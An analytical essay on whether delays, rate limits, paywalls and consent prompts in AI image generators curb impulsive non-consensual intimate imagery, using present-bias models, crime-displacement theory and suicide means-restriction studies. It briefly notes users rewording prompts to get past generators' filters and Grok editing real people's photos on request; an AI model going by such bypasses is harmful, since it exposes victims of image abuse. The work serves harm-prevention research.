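# Whether friction and delay in image and video generators reduce impulsive abuse

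## What friction means in an image or video generator

Image and video generators are AI systems that turn a written request, often with an uploaded photo, into a new picture or clip. The popular ones take seconds or minutes, and many are free to try. Some people use them to make sexual images of real people without their consent. A common technical safeguard is a filter, a rule or classifier that refuses certain requests. Friction instead leaves the output available but requires more time, effort, money or attention to get it. The hope that friction might prevent abuse comes from research on suicide, where making a lethal method harder to reach has often saved lives. It rests on the guess that much image abuse is impulsive too.

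### The abuse at issue

The main concern is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. One common way to make it is nudification, the use of software to turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude or near-nude. If the person is a child, the result is child sexual abuse material. Newspapers often call these images "deepfake pornography", but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that activists reject the phrase because "pornography" implies consent. People also depend on the same easy tools to harass someone with a stream of edited pictures or to make humiliating fakes, which need not be sexual.

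Victims describe humiliation, violation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image even when the picture is wholly synthetic, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025). Ding and colleagues add financial and reputational damage, and say that women and girls more widely withdraw from online life for fear of harassment. In a survey of 16,000 people by Umbach and colleagues, cited in *Traces of Abuse* (2026), 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse, which includes abuse involving real photographs.

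### Friction and its forms

Researchers who design software use "friction" in much the same sense. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, define design friction as constraints that "slow, interrupt, or redirect" an otherwise effortless workflow. They collected 73 such designs from 24 papers and sorted most of them into three groups, which ask more of the user, restrict access, or change the system's output. Restricting access, which means delaying or gating something the user could otherwise have at once, matters most for image abuse. In one of their prototypes, the chatbot's answer stayed hidden until the user moved a slider, then appeared for 15 seconds before locking again.

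In image generators, and in the websites built for nudification, friction takes five main forms.

- A wait. The image service Midjourney has a slow "Relax" mode that puts requests in a queue, and in 2024 the queue generally took up to ten minutes per job.
- A rate limit, which caps how many outputs one account can get in a given time. In spring 2026 Google gave free users of its Gemini app up to 20 images a day and its highest-paying subscribers up to 1,000.
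- A confirmation step. Of 20 nudification websites that Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024) walked through for *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, seven told users, at the age check or just before generation, that they must have the consent of the person in the photograph.
- An account or identity check. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* limits image editing to users aged 18 or over. For a minor that rule removes access; for an adult, any proof of age it calls for is friction.
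- A payment. In January 2026 the social network X restricted image-making through the public account of its chatbot, Grok, to paying subscribers.

Companies did not add most of this friction to prevent abuse. Google attributes its daily limits to high demand. Gibson and colleagues found eight nudification sites that sold faster generation and ten that sold a better place in the queue, while four let visitors start generating without logging in. Ways to make people wait therefore already exist, even in the part of the market that serves abuse most directly, but at present how long customers wait depends on what they pay.

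The forms of friction also have different effects. A cap of 20 images a day limits volume but doesn't slow the first image, and one image is enough to humiliate a classmate. A delay, meaning friction that consists only of waiting, slows the first image too. A cooling-off delay is deliberately long enough to outlast the impulse. Chen and Gero tried long waits for their chatbot but dropped them because a lockout seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and risked feeling like a punishment. They allow that long waits may suit cases where the aim is to discourage use.

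Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, recommend waiting periods and timeouts for "save me from myself" cases, in which they say users have clear goals and are motivated to change. A shopper who regrets one-click purchases welcomes the pause, but a person who wants to degrade a former partner may not, and there the pause protects the former partner. Findings about self-control therefore apply only to people who would, on reflection, rather not have made the image, and we can't assume in advance how many makers this describes.

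### What friction is not

A filter must detect that an output is abusive before it can block it, which can be difficult. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public requests to Grok and found that many were for small edits, such as changing the clothes or pose, or copying an outfit from a second picture. Such a request can look harmless on its own, and the abuse becomes clear only when the photograph, the request and the result are considered together. A wait or a daily cap doesn't depend on detecting abuse because it applies to every request, so it also burdens every honest user. When Chen and Gero tested six kinds of friction on 24 people, all six increased the workload and the time a task took.

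X used both friction and a filter in the same month. The paywall was friction, and the filter was a set of technical restrictions X announced that were meant to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. If a user can get past a filter by rewording the request three times, the filter is in effect only friction, because it adds a few minutes of effort without blocking the image.

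Most American law on the subject punishes people after the abuse has happened. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that only five explicitly target technology makers or platforms. Most target individuals who create, solicit or spread the images. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours, but by then the image exists and people have seen it.

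Education, which tries to change what people think is acceptable, works earlier than any of these and doesn't change the tool. Criminologists make similar distinctions within situational prevention, which changes the setting of a crime instead of the offender. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* has separate columns for measures that increase the effort of a crime (steering locks, entry phones), those that increase the risk of getting caught, and those that remove excuses (posted rules, appeals to conscience). Situational prevention tries to change the chance of capture but "makes no attempt to manipulate punishment", according to the Center's *Step 40*.

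Real measures usually combine friction with something else that could deter abuse. Signing up with a verified account takes effort and also removes anonymity. A paywall costs money and may attach a name to the user. A box that reads "Do you have this person's consent?" requires a click and also conveys a moral message. If abuse falls after a company introduces one of these measures, it is unclear from the fall alone whether the added effort or expense, the fear of exposure, or the moral message caused it.

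### From four steps to one

Before 2022, friction came from the difficulty of making a convincing fake. It took skill with Photoshop or patience with early AI models whose results often looked wrong, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) recount in *Video Deepfake Abuse*. Two image generators released that year required very different levels of effort. OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 in April on its own servers. Users had to register, verify an email address and state their intentions, and OpenAI suspended suspicious accounts. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. DreamBooth, a technique introduced a month later, could teach such a model a particular person's appearance from three to five photographs.

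Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of individuals, whereas models derived from Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making them. This contrast suggests that a company's choices can affect abuse, but it is weak evidence that friction does, because OpenAI also filtered prompts and outputs and had removed sexual material from the training data.

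Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that were usually needed to make and distribute an image of this kind, even after 2022. The maker had to find a capable tool, typically a nudification app, a website or a specially adapted model. They then had to obtain a photograph of the target and upload it. The tool generated the fake in private, and the maker had to take it somewhere else to distribute it. Each step took effort, and the gap between making the image and publishing it gave the maker time to decide not to share it.

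Grok on X closed that gap. The chatbot is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has been part of X since December 2024. Image editing arrived a year later, and within weeks users were using it against real people in very large numbers. Because the tool is built into the social network, users don't have to look for it. The photograph is often already in the target's own post, or the user attaches one to the reply. Grok posts the result in the same public thread. One written request therefore replaces all four steps, and it can show the result to the target and the target's followers at once.

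xAI and X decided that Grok would edit other people's photographs on request and that the results would appear in the thread. The underlying model required neither, and Grok also has a website and a phone app where a request need not produce a public post. A company that offers a generator always sets how much effort a request takes, and leaving that effort near zero is a design choice.

### Open-weight models and displacement

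An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own machine. Stable Diffusion is the standard example. Stability AI released it with terms of use and a filter for sexual content, but nobody could enforce the terms, and users could disable the filter with a trivial change to the code. A compulsory wait would be just as hard to enforce, because no company handles the request when the model runs on a private computer. Running such a model does take some skill, however. People without it depend on nudification apps and on sites that host ready-made versions, chiefly Civitai and Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues argue that barriers on these sites and apps still matter even when determined users can get round them.

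Displacement means that the act moves to another tool, place or method instead of being prevented; suicide researchers call a change of method "substitution". The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five things an offender may change: the time, place, target, tactic or type of offence. Several of these changes are easy with image generators. A user can come back when the daily cap resets, open a different app, or download a model. They may even be able to reach the same model another way. Ding and colleagues note that after X put Grok's public replies behind a paywall, journalists found that people who did not pay could still make images through Grok's website and app.

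### The question in testable form

Whether friction lowers total harm depends partly on how much abuse moves to other tools. The policing centre's definition includes a simple calculation that applies here. If a new wait leads to 100 fewer abusive images on one generator and 50 more on others, the net reduction is 50. But this treats all images as equally harmful. If *N* is the number of images prevented at the tool, *M* is the number of extra images elsewhere, and *h* and *k* are the average harm of each, friction helps only if *N* × *h* is greater than *M* × *k*. In the example, total harm would stay the same if the displaced images were on average twice as harmful as the ones prevented.

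The harm per image could rise or fall when someone switches tools. A person who gives up on a mainstream tool that makes bikini pictures may turn to a nudification site, and nine of the 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues offered to show the person in the photograph in a sexual act. On the other hand, an image made in a private app does not automatically appear under the victim's own post, and some makers may never publish it.

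Research on ordinary crime doesn't justify assuming that displacement is total or that it is absent. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's summary, *The Evidence on Displacement*, 26% of 572 separate checks found displacement, while 27% found the opposite, a fall in crime that the measure had not targeted. A later review, CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies. This higher share isn't directly comparable because it counts studies rather than checks, and a study that runs many checks is counted if even one finds displacement.

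The policing centre adds that opportunistic offenders are less likely than committed ones to move elsewhere, partly because offending somewhere unfamiliar takes effort and carries risk. Its examples come largely from streets, shops and cash machines. The same may not be true of image generators, because a user can find another one with a web search.

*M* is harder to measure than *N*. A company can estimate *N* by counting abusive requests on its own service before and after it adds a wait. The extra images made elsewhere appear on other companies' servers, if at all, and those made at home on a downloaded model may leave no record until somebody shares them.

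## Why a short delay might stop an abusive act, and when it would not

A wait prevents an abusive image, rather than just postponing it, only if something changes while the user waits. Economists, psychologists and criminologists have different accounts of what could change. Their accounts also differ on where in the process a wait should go, how long it should last, and what the people it stops will do next.

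### Present bias

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now over anything that happens later. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, express it with a short formula. A person values a series of good and bad experiences as

*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + …)

where *u*₀ is the experience now, *u*₁ the one in the next period, and so on. Ordinary impatience is *δ*, which shrinks each further period by the same proportion. Present bias is *β*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks everything except the present. At *β* = 1 there is no bias.

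Making an abusive image fits what O'Donoghue and Rabin call immediate rewards, where the pleasure comes at once and the negative consequences come later. Present-biased people do such things too soon. Crime often follows the same pattern. *Time and Punishment*, a study of 6,504 adolescents, notes that the money and the thrill tend to come immediately and the penalty later.

Suppose the image is worth *v* to the person making it and later does that person harm *c*, through guilt, punishment or lost friends. Setting *δ* = 1 leaves out ordinary impatience. On an instant tool, the image's net value to that person is *v* − *βc*. If the tool delivers it tomorrow, the reward and the harm both lie in the future, and the net value is *β*(*v* − *c*). A person will therefore make the image on the instant tool but not order it from the slow one if *v* is between *βc* and *c*. With the invented values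 *v* = 80, *c* = 100 and *β* = 0.75, the net value is 80 − 75 = 5 for the instant image and 0.75 × (−20) = −15 for the delayed one.

A queue, in which the user submits a request now and gets the picture later, should therefore deter some people. If the user instead decides again after the wait, the delay should deter nobody, because the reward is immediate again and the sum is back to 5.

The effect is also limited in size. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated *β* at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. If 0.750 held for image abuse, a queue would change the decision only for people whose reward was worth between 75% and 100% of the cost they expected. *c* includes only costs to the maker, so someone who expects no punishment and feels no guilt has a *c* near zero, and a queue would not deter them.

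O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that people who foresee their own weakness give in to immediate rewards sooner than people who don't, because holding out tonight seems less worthwhile if you expect to give in tomorrow. Repeat offenders who know their habits may therefore not respond to a queue as beginners do.

### Hot and cold states

Even a wait followed by a fresh decision might work, because the feelings that drive impulsive acts subside. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, attributes such acts to "visceral factors" such as hunger, sexual desire, anger, pain and craving. People take these feelings into account sensibly when they are mild, but intense ones crowd out almost every other goal. They narrow attention to the present, to whatever would relieve them, and to oneself, so people who are angry or in pain tend to be selfish. The other goals return when the feeling subsides. In the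 terms used above, *c* shrinks while the feeling lasts and then grows back.

Loewenstein offers this explanation as an alternative to present bias, which doesn't explain why people are impulsive about food, sex and revenge in particular. His evidence includes Christensen-Szalanski's 1984 study of pregnant women. Most of the women planned to do without anaesthesia, and most of those who gave a preference reversed it once labour began. None reversed it before labour. If closeness in time caused the reversals, some women should have changed their minds as the date approached.

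By the same theory, what a waiting screen shows may also matter. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children who could have a better treat by waiting found it harder to wait when a treat was in front of them. Telling them to ignore the sweets, or to think of chocolate bars as little brown logs, helped them hold out. Waiting for sweets is very different from waiting for a fake nude, but showing a blurred preview of the result, or the target's photograph beside a progress bar, looks like a bad idea.

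In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) tested how sexual arousal changes what people say they are willing to do. They asked 35 male students at Berkeley about their sexual preferences and how far they would go to get sex, including whether they would slip a date a drug. Students answered either in their normal state or while masturbating to erotic photographs. Aroused students reported more willingness to do morally questionable things, though every answer was hypothetical.

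Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, found a weakness in this design. The aroused students had a harder task, with three panels to manage on the screen, and their average answers rose from about 36 to about 53 on a 100-point scale. Careless clicking would also push answers towards the middle of the scale. They therefore played erotic or neutral stories to men and women through headphones, in two experiments with 84 and 86 people. Arousal still raised people's estimates of how likely they were to act in sexually disinhibited ways, and it had no effect on non-sexual behaviour. But they left out the questions about date rape, which come closest to image abuse, so their replication doesn't cover harm to an unwilling person.

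*Arousal and Economic Decision Making (2016)* reports that arousing images had a negligible effect on impatience in general. This is evidence against the idea that people in a heated state are rash about everything. It is weaker evidence against Loewenstein's account, because he holds that hunger makes a person impatient for food but not for money.

A cooling-off delay has to outlast the feeling that prompts the act. The psychologists Verduyn and Lavrijsen say emotions last from a couple of seconds to several hours or more, with shame, disgust and fear among the shorter ones. When they asked over 200 high-school students to recall recent emotions, episodes of sadness averaged 120 hours, as Jarrett (2014) reports in *Why sadness lasts longer than other emotions*. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth (2026)* includes accounts from teachers of pupils who use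 fake explicit images to retaliate after a rejection. A ten-minute delay might be long enough for a flash of anger to pass, but it would do little for a teenager who is miserable for five days.

### Thinking during the wait

A wait might also work because it gives people time to think about the choice. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016), in *Waiting to Choose*, tested this with 122 online workers who had to divide a set of tedious tasks between two one-hour work periods. Putting tasks off usually increased the total number. Some workers chose immediately after learning the terms, and others had to wait an hour after learning them. Workers put every task in the first period in 46% of choices without the wait and 73% with it.

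Two other groups help explain why. Workers in one group also waited an hour but learned the terms only at the end, and they chose much like workers who hadn't waited. Waiting therefore helped only when people knew what they were deciding. Workers in the other group chose immediately between two future work periods. If present bias alone explained the effect of waiting, they should have improved as much as those who knew the terms while they waited, but they showed only 40% of that improvement.

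The researchers then tested a waiting period at a grocery in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Customers got a coupon for one bag of flour that gained a bag for each day they kept it, up to five. When customers could redeem the coupon the day they received it, 25% did so at the first opportunity, compared with 9% when they had to wait a day.

These results come from some of the best-controlled studies of waiting, but the participants used the time to serve their own interests better. Like other findings about self-control, the results apply only to people who would regret making the image. Someone who wants to hurt a former partner may use the hour to choose a crueller picture.

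The three accounts lead to different advice about where to put the wait.

| Where the wait falls | Present bias | Hot and cold states | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user can write a request | No effect | Helps if it outlasts the feeling | Helps only if the user already has the picture in mind |
| After the request, with a second decision at the end | No effect | Helps if it outlasts the feeling | Helps |
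| After the request, with automatic delivery | Helps | Little effect on making the image, though the user may be too calm to share it | Little effect, unless the user thinks to cancel |

A company could learn a good deal about which mechanism matters by randomising users among these three designs. Until someone does, the middle design seems the most promising for image abuse, since two of the three theories support it and the evidence for the third theory implies a fairly narrow effect. Existing queues mostly follow the last design, which carries out a request made in anger even if the anger has passed.

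Chen and Schmidt, who argue for "positive friction" in AI products, sort friction into four types by whether it holds action back or prompts it, and whether it serves a goal the user already has or opens up other possibilities. Only the self-control type rests on the hot-and-cold account. Another type interrupts people who are acting automatically, for example with a dialog box that makes them reconsider. This could matter for users who have never thought of a bikini edit as abuse. *Time and Punishment* similarly distinguishes people who discount future consequences from people who don't consider them at all, and the second group has more to gain from an interruption. Chen and Schmidt also point out that X's "Read before you post" prompt reached only people who reshared or replied, not the creators of harmful material. A wait inside a generator would reach the creator. But their model only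 classifies designs, using existing products as examples, and they don't test whether any of the designs reduces harm.

### The offender who weighs costs

A delay could deter offenders even if they are not overcome by emotion. The rational-choice account of crime treats an offence as a decision, however hasty, in which the offender weighs effort and risk against reward. On this account, a wait adds effort, which deters people for whom the image was barely worth making, whether or not they calm down, though a short wait deters few of them.

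This account is most useful for explaining what people do after they are blocked. An older view held that offenders are driven to offend, so blocking one crime produces another. The criminologist Barnes traces the belief that such displacement is inevitable to these "hydraulic" theories. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) describes the conventional view at the time, that physical obstacles merely suppress an impulse that will emerge later, "perhaps in even more harmful form".

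In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) replaced the hydraulic picture with the idea that each kind of crime has "choice-structuring properties", its particular combination of opportunities, costs and benefits. People who find one crime blocked will move to another only if its properties also suit them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* argues that even professional bank robbers have no fixed sum they must steal, and would commit fewer robberies if robbery became difficult and risky.

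For an image generator, the relevant properties include its price, its speed, the skill it requires, how explicit the result can be, whether the user's name is attached, and who sees the picture. Someone who used Grok to humiliate a woman in front of her followers would not get that audience from a private nudification app. Someone who wanted a sexual picture for himself may prefer the app to Grok. The theory therefore predicts that a delay on Grok would be much more likely to make the second user switch to the app than the first, while the hydraulic view predicts that both would switch.

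### A simple model

The previous section compared the images prevented at a tool with the extra images made elsewhere. It is easier to see what drives the result if the same comparison uses shares. Take all the abusive acts that would have happened on a tool without friction. After the company adds friction, users still complete a share *q* of them there. Of the acts it stops, a share *s* moves elsewhere, and each of those does *r* times the original harm. Total harm, relative to before, is

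*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s* × *r*

If the result is below 1, friction has reduced harm. Subtracting the formula from 1 leaves (1 − *q*) × (1 − *s* × *r*), so friction increases harm only if the acts that move are numerous and harmful enough to make *s* × *r* greater than 1. The value of *q* affects the size of the gain or loss, but not which of the two occurs.

In an invented example, let *q* = 0.4, *s* = 0.3 and *r* = 1, so that friction stops 60% of acts on the tool, 30% of the stopped acts move elsewhere, and each of those does the same harm as before. Total harm is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 of its level without friction, a fall of 42%. If each displaced act is twice as harmful, total harm is 0.76, a fall of 24%. With *s* = 0.8 and *r* = 1.5, it is 1.12, a rise of 12%.

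Using a single *s* for everybody hides the most important difference, between people who would make one image on a whim and people committed to making them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one-off users have *q* = 0.3, *s* = 0.1 and *r* = 1, and committed users have *q* = 0.6, *s* = 0.9 and *r* = 1.5. Harm from the one-off group falls to 0.37 times its old level, and harm from the committed group rises to 1.14 times its old level. The change in total harm depends on how much of the original harm each group caused.

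| Share of original harm from one-off users | Total harm after friction |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.06 |

Friction breaks even when one-off users cause about 18% of the harm, and they can fall short of that even when they are most of the users. Imagine 90 one-off users who make one image each and 10 committed users who make 50 each, all equally harmful. The one-off users make only 90 of the 590 images, or 15%, so friction raises total harm by about 2%. The company might still reasonably announce a success, because abusive images on its own service would fall by about 45%.

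The mix of people stopped also affects how long a wait should be. A wait of a few minutes mostly stops people with little invested, who are unlikely to go elsewhere. A wait of a day also stops some committed users, who are the most likely to find another tool. Each extra hour is worth adding only if *s* × *r* is below 1 for the additional people it stops, and the average for everyone stopped can stay below 1 after that is no longer true.

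The actual mix and the size of *s* are empirical questions that later sections address. The formula leaves out the burden on honest users.

### Four ways it could fail

Critics can raise four objections to friction. Two of them, that planned abuse outlasts any delay and that people get used to waiting, only push *q* towards 1, so at worst friction is a pointless nuisance. The other two are more serious. People may treat the obstacle as a game, or a delay may lead them to find better tools, and either could leave victims worse off.

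Some abuse is planned, and a short delay may not stop it. Teachers in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* describe pupils who use fake images to pressure others into complying with demands, and those pupils can wait a day. Anger may also return after a delay, for example if someone sees the target at school every morning. A study could test whether delays prevent abuse by varying the length of the wait and following users for weeks, because a one-day follow-up would wrongly count images made later as prevented. If completed requests barely fall as the wait increases from a minute to a day, or if most users who gave up return within a month, delays mostly fail to prevent abuse. If completed requests drop steeply in the first hour and those users stay away, many of the acts were impulsive.

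The effect of habit is harder to judge in advance. A user who has waited 20 times may submit a request and do something else until it finishes, so the wait no longer interrupts anything. If that raised *q* from 0.4 to 0.9 in the first example above, the reduction in harm would shrink from 42% to 7%. A company could check this by comparing how the same people respond to their first and twentieth waits. It would have to allow for dropouts, because users who reach the twentieth wait are more determined to begin with. If the effect held steady among people who kept using the tool, that would count against the objection.

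An obstacle can also attract people who enjoy beating it. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* cites studies of prompts that users rephrased to get round a chatbot's protections. These people would commit abusive acts that would not otherwise have happened, so the formula needs an extra term, *a*, for the harm from those acts as a share of the original total. In the first example, *a* would have to reach 0.42 to cancel the benefit. I expect plain waits to cause much less of this problem than filters, because waiting isn't a puzzle, but users can also get round a wait by using several accounts in parallel. Signs that users were treating the obstacle as a game would be a rise in attempts per user, people sharing workarounds in public, and abusive requests from accounts that had never made one. Obstacles that can be beaten don't always attract many people. Kamachee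 and colleagues note that researchers got some sexual images past the safeguards on DALL-E 2, without any sign of people using it at scale against individuals.

The objection about better tools is the most worrying, because moving to them raises both *s* and *r*, and the effect can last. A person who spends a day's delay installing an open-weight model has to learn how only once, and can then make every later image privately, with little effort and no filters. One displaced act could then lead to dozens, all of which belong in *r*. A lasting rise in visits to nudification sites and in downloads of adapted models after a mainstream tool slows down would be evidence of this, and the strongest evidence would be a rise in how many images each person who moved goes on to make. A spike in searches that fades within days would suggest that people looked around and gave up. This kind of displacement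 also offers the easiest test of the choice-structuring account against the hydraulic one. If the people who move are mostly those who wanted explicit pictures for private use, and those who wanted a public audience mostly stop, Cornish and Clarke are right about what drives displacement.

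## What happened to suicide when a lethal method was removed

For abusive images, it is hard to observe what share of blocked acts move elsewhere or how much harm they do there. Suicide researchers have studied both questions for half a century, because governments record deaths by method and some have taken a common method away. These cases are natural experiments, meaning changes that researchers did not assign and whose effects they estimate by comparing years or places. Most of the measures below removed a method or physically blocked it. Friction is weaker, since it leaves the thing obtainable, so these results are more likely to overstate than understate what a delay could do. (Crisis lines such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland offer free support at any hour.)

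In the broadest summary, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) gathered 20 systematic reviews covering 179 studies from 32 countries. They concluded that barriers at jumping sites and bans on highly hazardous pesticides reduce suicide. Ending the supply of toxic domestic gas reduced suicides by gas, though some people switched to other methods, and the evidence on firearm restrictions pointed to small effects.

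Steeg and colleagues also rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality. A review got that rating for two or more serious weaknesses, usually that the reviewers had not registered a protocol in advance and had not listed their reasons for excluding each study. Four of the 12 came out before the main registry for such protocols opened or within two years afterward. The rating therefore mostly reflects how the reviewers worked and reported, and is of little use for judging whether barriers or bans save lives. A more basic problem is that most of the 179 studies are observational, and Steeg and colleagues did not reassess their quality.

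### Domestic gas in Britain

In the 1950s the gas that British homes used for cooking and heating was poisonous, and about half of all suicides in England and Wales involved it. Suppliers then gradually made it non-toxic. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) compared death rates by age and sex from 1960 to 1971. Gas suicides fell sharply in every group as the gas became less toxic, while suicides by other methods generally rose.

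Lester gives the counts for England and Wales in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*. In 1958 there were 5,298 suicides, 2,637 of them by gas. In 1977 there were 3,944, eight of them by gas. Gas deaths fell by 2,629 and deaths by other methods rose by 1,275, so the annual total fell by 1,354, or about a quarter. If all the additional people who died by other methods would otherwise have used gas, displacement offset just under half of the fall in gas deaths, and *s* in the simple model would be 0.48.

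The true share may be lower, because the economy was getting worse. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides by other methods tracked unemployment between 1955 and 1980, with a correlation of 0.88, so some of the 1,275 extra deaths would probably have happened anyway. The gas change also may not explain the whole fall in suicides. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, found that suicides by nearly every other method also fell among older men, which suggests that something else was lowering their suicide rate too. Among women and younger men, a rise in suicides by one other method offset part of the benefit.

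Clarke and Mayhew (1988) report in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that suicides rose in most other European countries while they fell in England and Wales. A general European improvement is therefore unlikely to explain the fall. However, several other countries that made their gas safe had no overall decline. Lim, Buckley and colleagues (2021) report in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* that the overall suicide rate fell by 18% in Switzerland but rose by 20% in Japan, 31% in the Netherlands and 34% in Belgium.

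Even complete displacement cannot explain the increase in Belgium, where gas suicides fell by about 0.6 per 100,000 people while suicides overall rose by 5.3. Displacement can at most replace the deaths that safer gas prevents, so something else was pushing suicide up. The Netherlands is harder to judge because gas had accounted for about a fifth of suicides. Clarke and Mayhew (1989) argued in *Crime as Opportunity* that a rising trend there hid the benefit of safer gas, but they could not rule out displacement, and Lester's own regression analysis found some.

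Lim and colleagues also looked for displacement to other methods across 29 restrictions on poisons of all kinds. Deaths by the restricted poison fell by a median of 1.18 per 100,000 people, while deaths by other methods fell by a median of only 0.09. They then fitted a line relating the two changes. They expected complete displacement to give a slope of −1 and found −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). This slope is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, because they used the change in other methods as the predictor. Those rates move for many unrelated reasons, and noise in a predictor pulls a slope towards zero. A rough calculation from the spread of the two sets of changes suggests that complete displacement would give a slope nearer −0.16, which is inside their interval. The medians are better evidence that most of the deaths did not shift to other methods.

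The reverse had happened a generation earlier, when gas suicide first became common in England and Wales. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) covers this period, from 1919 to 1935. Among men, the gas suicide rate rose from 1.1 to 8.5 per 100,000, while the rate for all other methods fell only from 21.0 to 20.1. Male suicide rose by 29% overall. The study could not compare this rise with the trend before it because the First World War had distorted earlier rates. Still, the figures suggest that the newly convenient method mostly added deaths rather than replacing older methods. If image abuse behaves similarly, a very easy generator creates abuse that would not otherwise have happened, and adding friction could prevent some of it.

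Criminologists took up the British case because it seemed to contradict the view that people blocked from one method simply turn to another. Clarke and Mayhew argued in 1988 that if opportunity affects even suicide, which people assume has deep motives, it should matter at least as much for crime, where motives are usually shallower. This inference holds only if displacement depends mainly on the strength of the motive. Gunnell and colleagues concluded that it also depends on whether people have another method they find acceptable. Substitutes for an image generator are easy to find, so even people with a shallow motive may switch to one.

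### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s Sri Lanka had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, 47 per 100,000 people, and pesticides accounted for about 80% of the deaths. The government banned the most toxic products in stages. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the overall rate has fallen by 70% since 1995, mainly because of this regulation. Other causes could have contributed over such a long period, so the effect of a single round of bans is easier to assess.

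*Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) examined three pesticides that the government phased out between 2008 and 2011. It used police records to project the 2001 to 2010 trend in suicide rates forward to 2015, then compared the projection with the actual rates. Between 2011 and 2015, the pesticide suicide rate halved, from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000, and the overall suicide rate fell by 21%, from 18.3 to 14.3. The suicide rate by other methods rose by only 2%.

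A comparison with the earlier trend suggests more displacement than those figures, which make it look negligible. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than the trend predicted and 394 more suicides by other methods. Deaths by other methods had been falling before the bans and then stopped falling, so their nearly flat rate was higher than expected. If the bans caused all of that excess, displacement replaced about 42% of the pesticide deaths they prevented. The article's text at one point gives the excess as 645 deaths instead of 394, but 394 fits better with its estimate that there were 495 fewer suicides overall than expected.

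The bans covered the whole country, so there was no comparison group, and the estimate depends on which years count as "before". If the period after the bans starts in 2008, pesticide suicides in 2015 were 71% below the trend instead of 51%. Total suicides were below their own trend in both versions. Unemployment was also falling, but steadily, which does not match the sharper drop in pesticide deaths.

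Hospital records help show that Sri Lanka's bans on highly hazardous pesticides saved lives mainly by making pesticide poisoning less deadly. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) examined 79,780 patients admitted to hospital after poisoning themselves. After the bans, the share of these patients who had taken pesticides fell by 18%, but the proportion of pesticide patients who died fell by 67%. This fits the conclusion of the Lancet review *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012) that many people do not look for another method, and that those who do tend to use a less lethal one.

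People who switch to a less lethal method of suicide often survive and may get help, whereas people who switch to another image generator usually get the image they wanted. In the simple model, a displaced suicide attempt has an average harm *r* well below 1, so a ban can save many lives even if most people switch. A displaced image may have an *r* of 1 or more, so the benefit of friction on a generator depends much more on people giving up.

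The Sri Lankan hospital study also found that banning pesticides of low toxicity was associated with no reduction in self-poisoning and a higher death rate among the patients. The most likely explanation is that some people used something more dangerous once the safer product was gone. Slowing only the milder image tools would similarly risk pushing users toward more harmful ones.

Complete bans also worked better than partial controls. Lim and colleagues found that banning a pesticide was more effective than requiring buyers to hold a licence, although deaths fell after Finland introduced such a licence. Steeg and colleagues describe another review of five studies in which regulators reduced access without a ban. Only one was large enough to give a reliable answer, and it found no reduction in self-poisoning with pesticides.

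### Barriers at bridges

Bridge barriers provide the most direct test of displacement by place, because the method remains available at other sites. Researchers compare deaths at the site before and after the barrier was built, and the better studies also count deaths at other sites. They usually report a rate ratio, which is the death rate after the barrier divided by the rate before. The best-rated review of jumping sites that Steeg and colleagues include pooled 12 studies and found a ratio of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.27), a fall of 91%. Steeg and colleagues did not calculate a ratio themselves.

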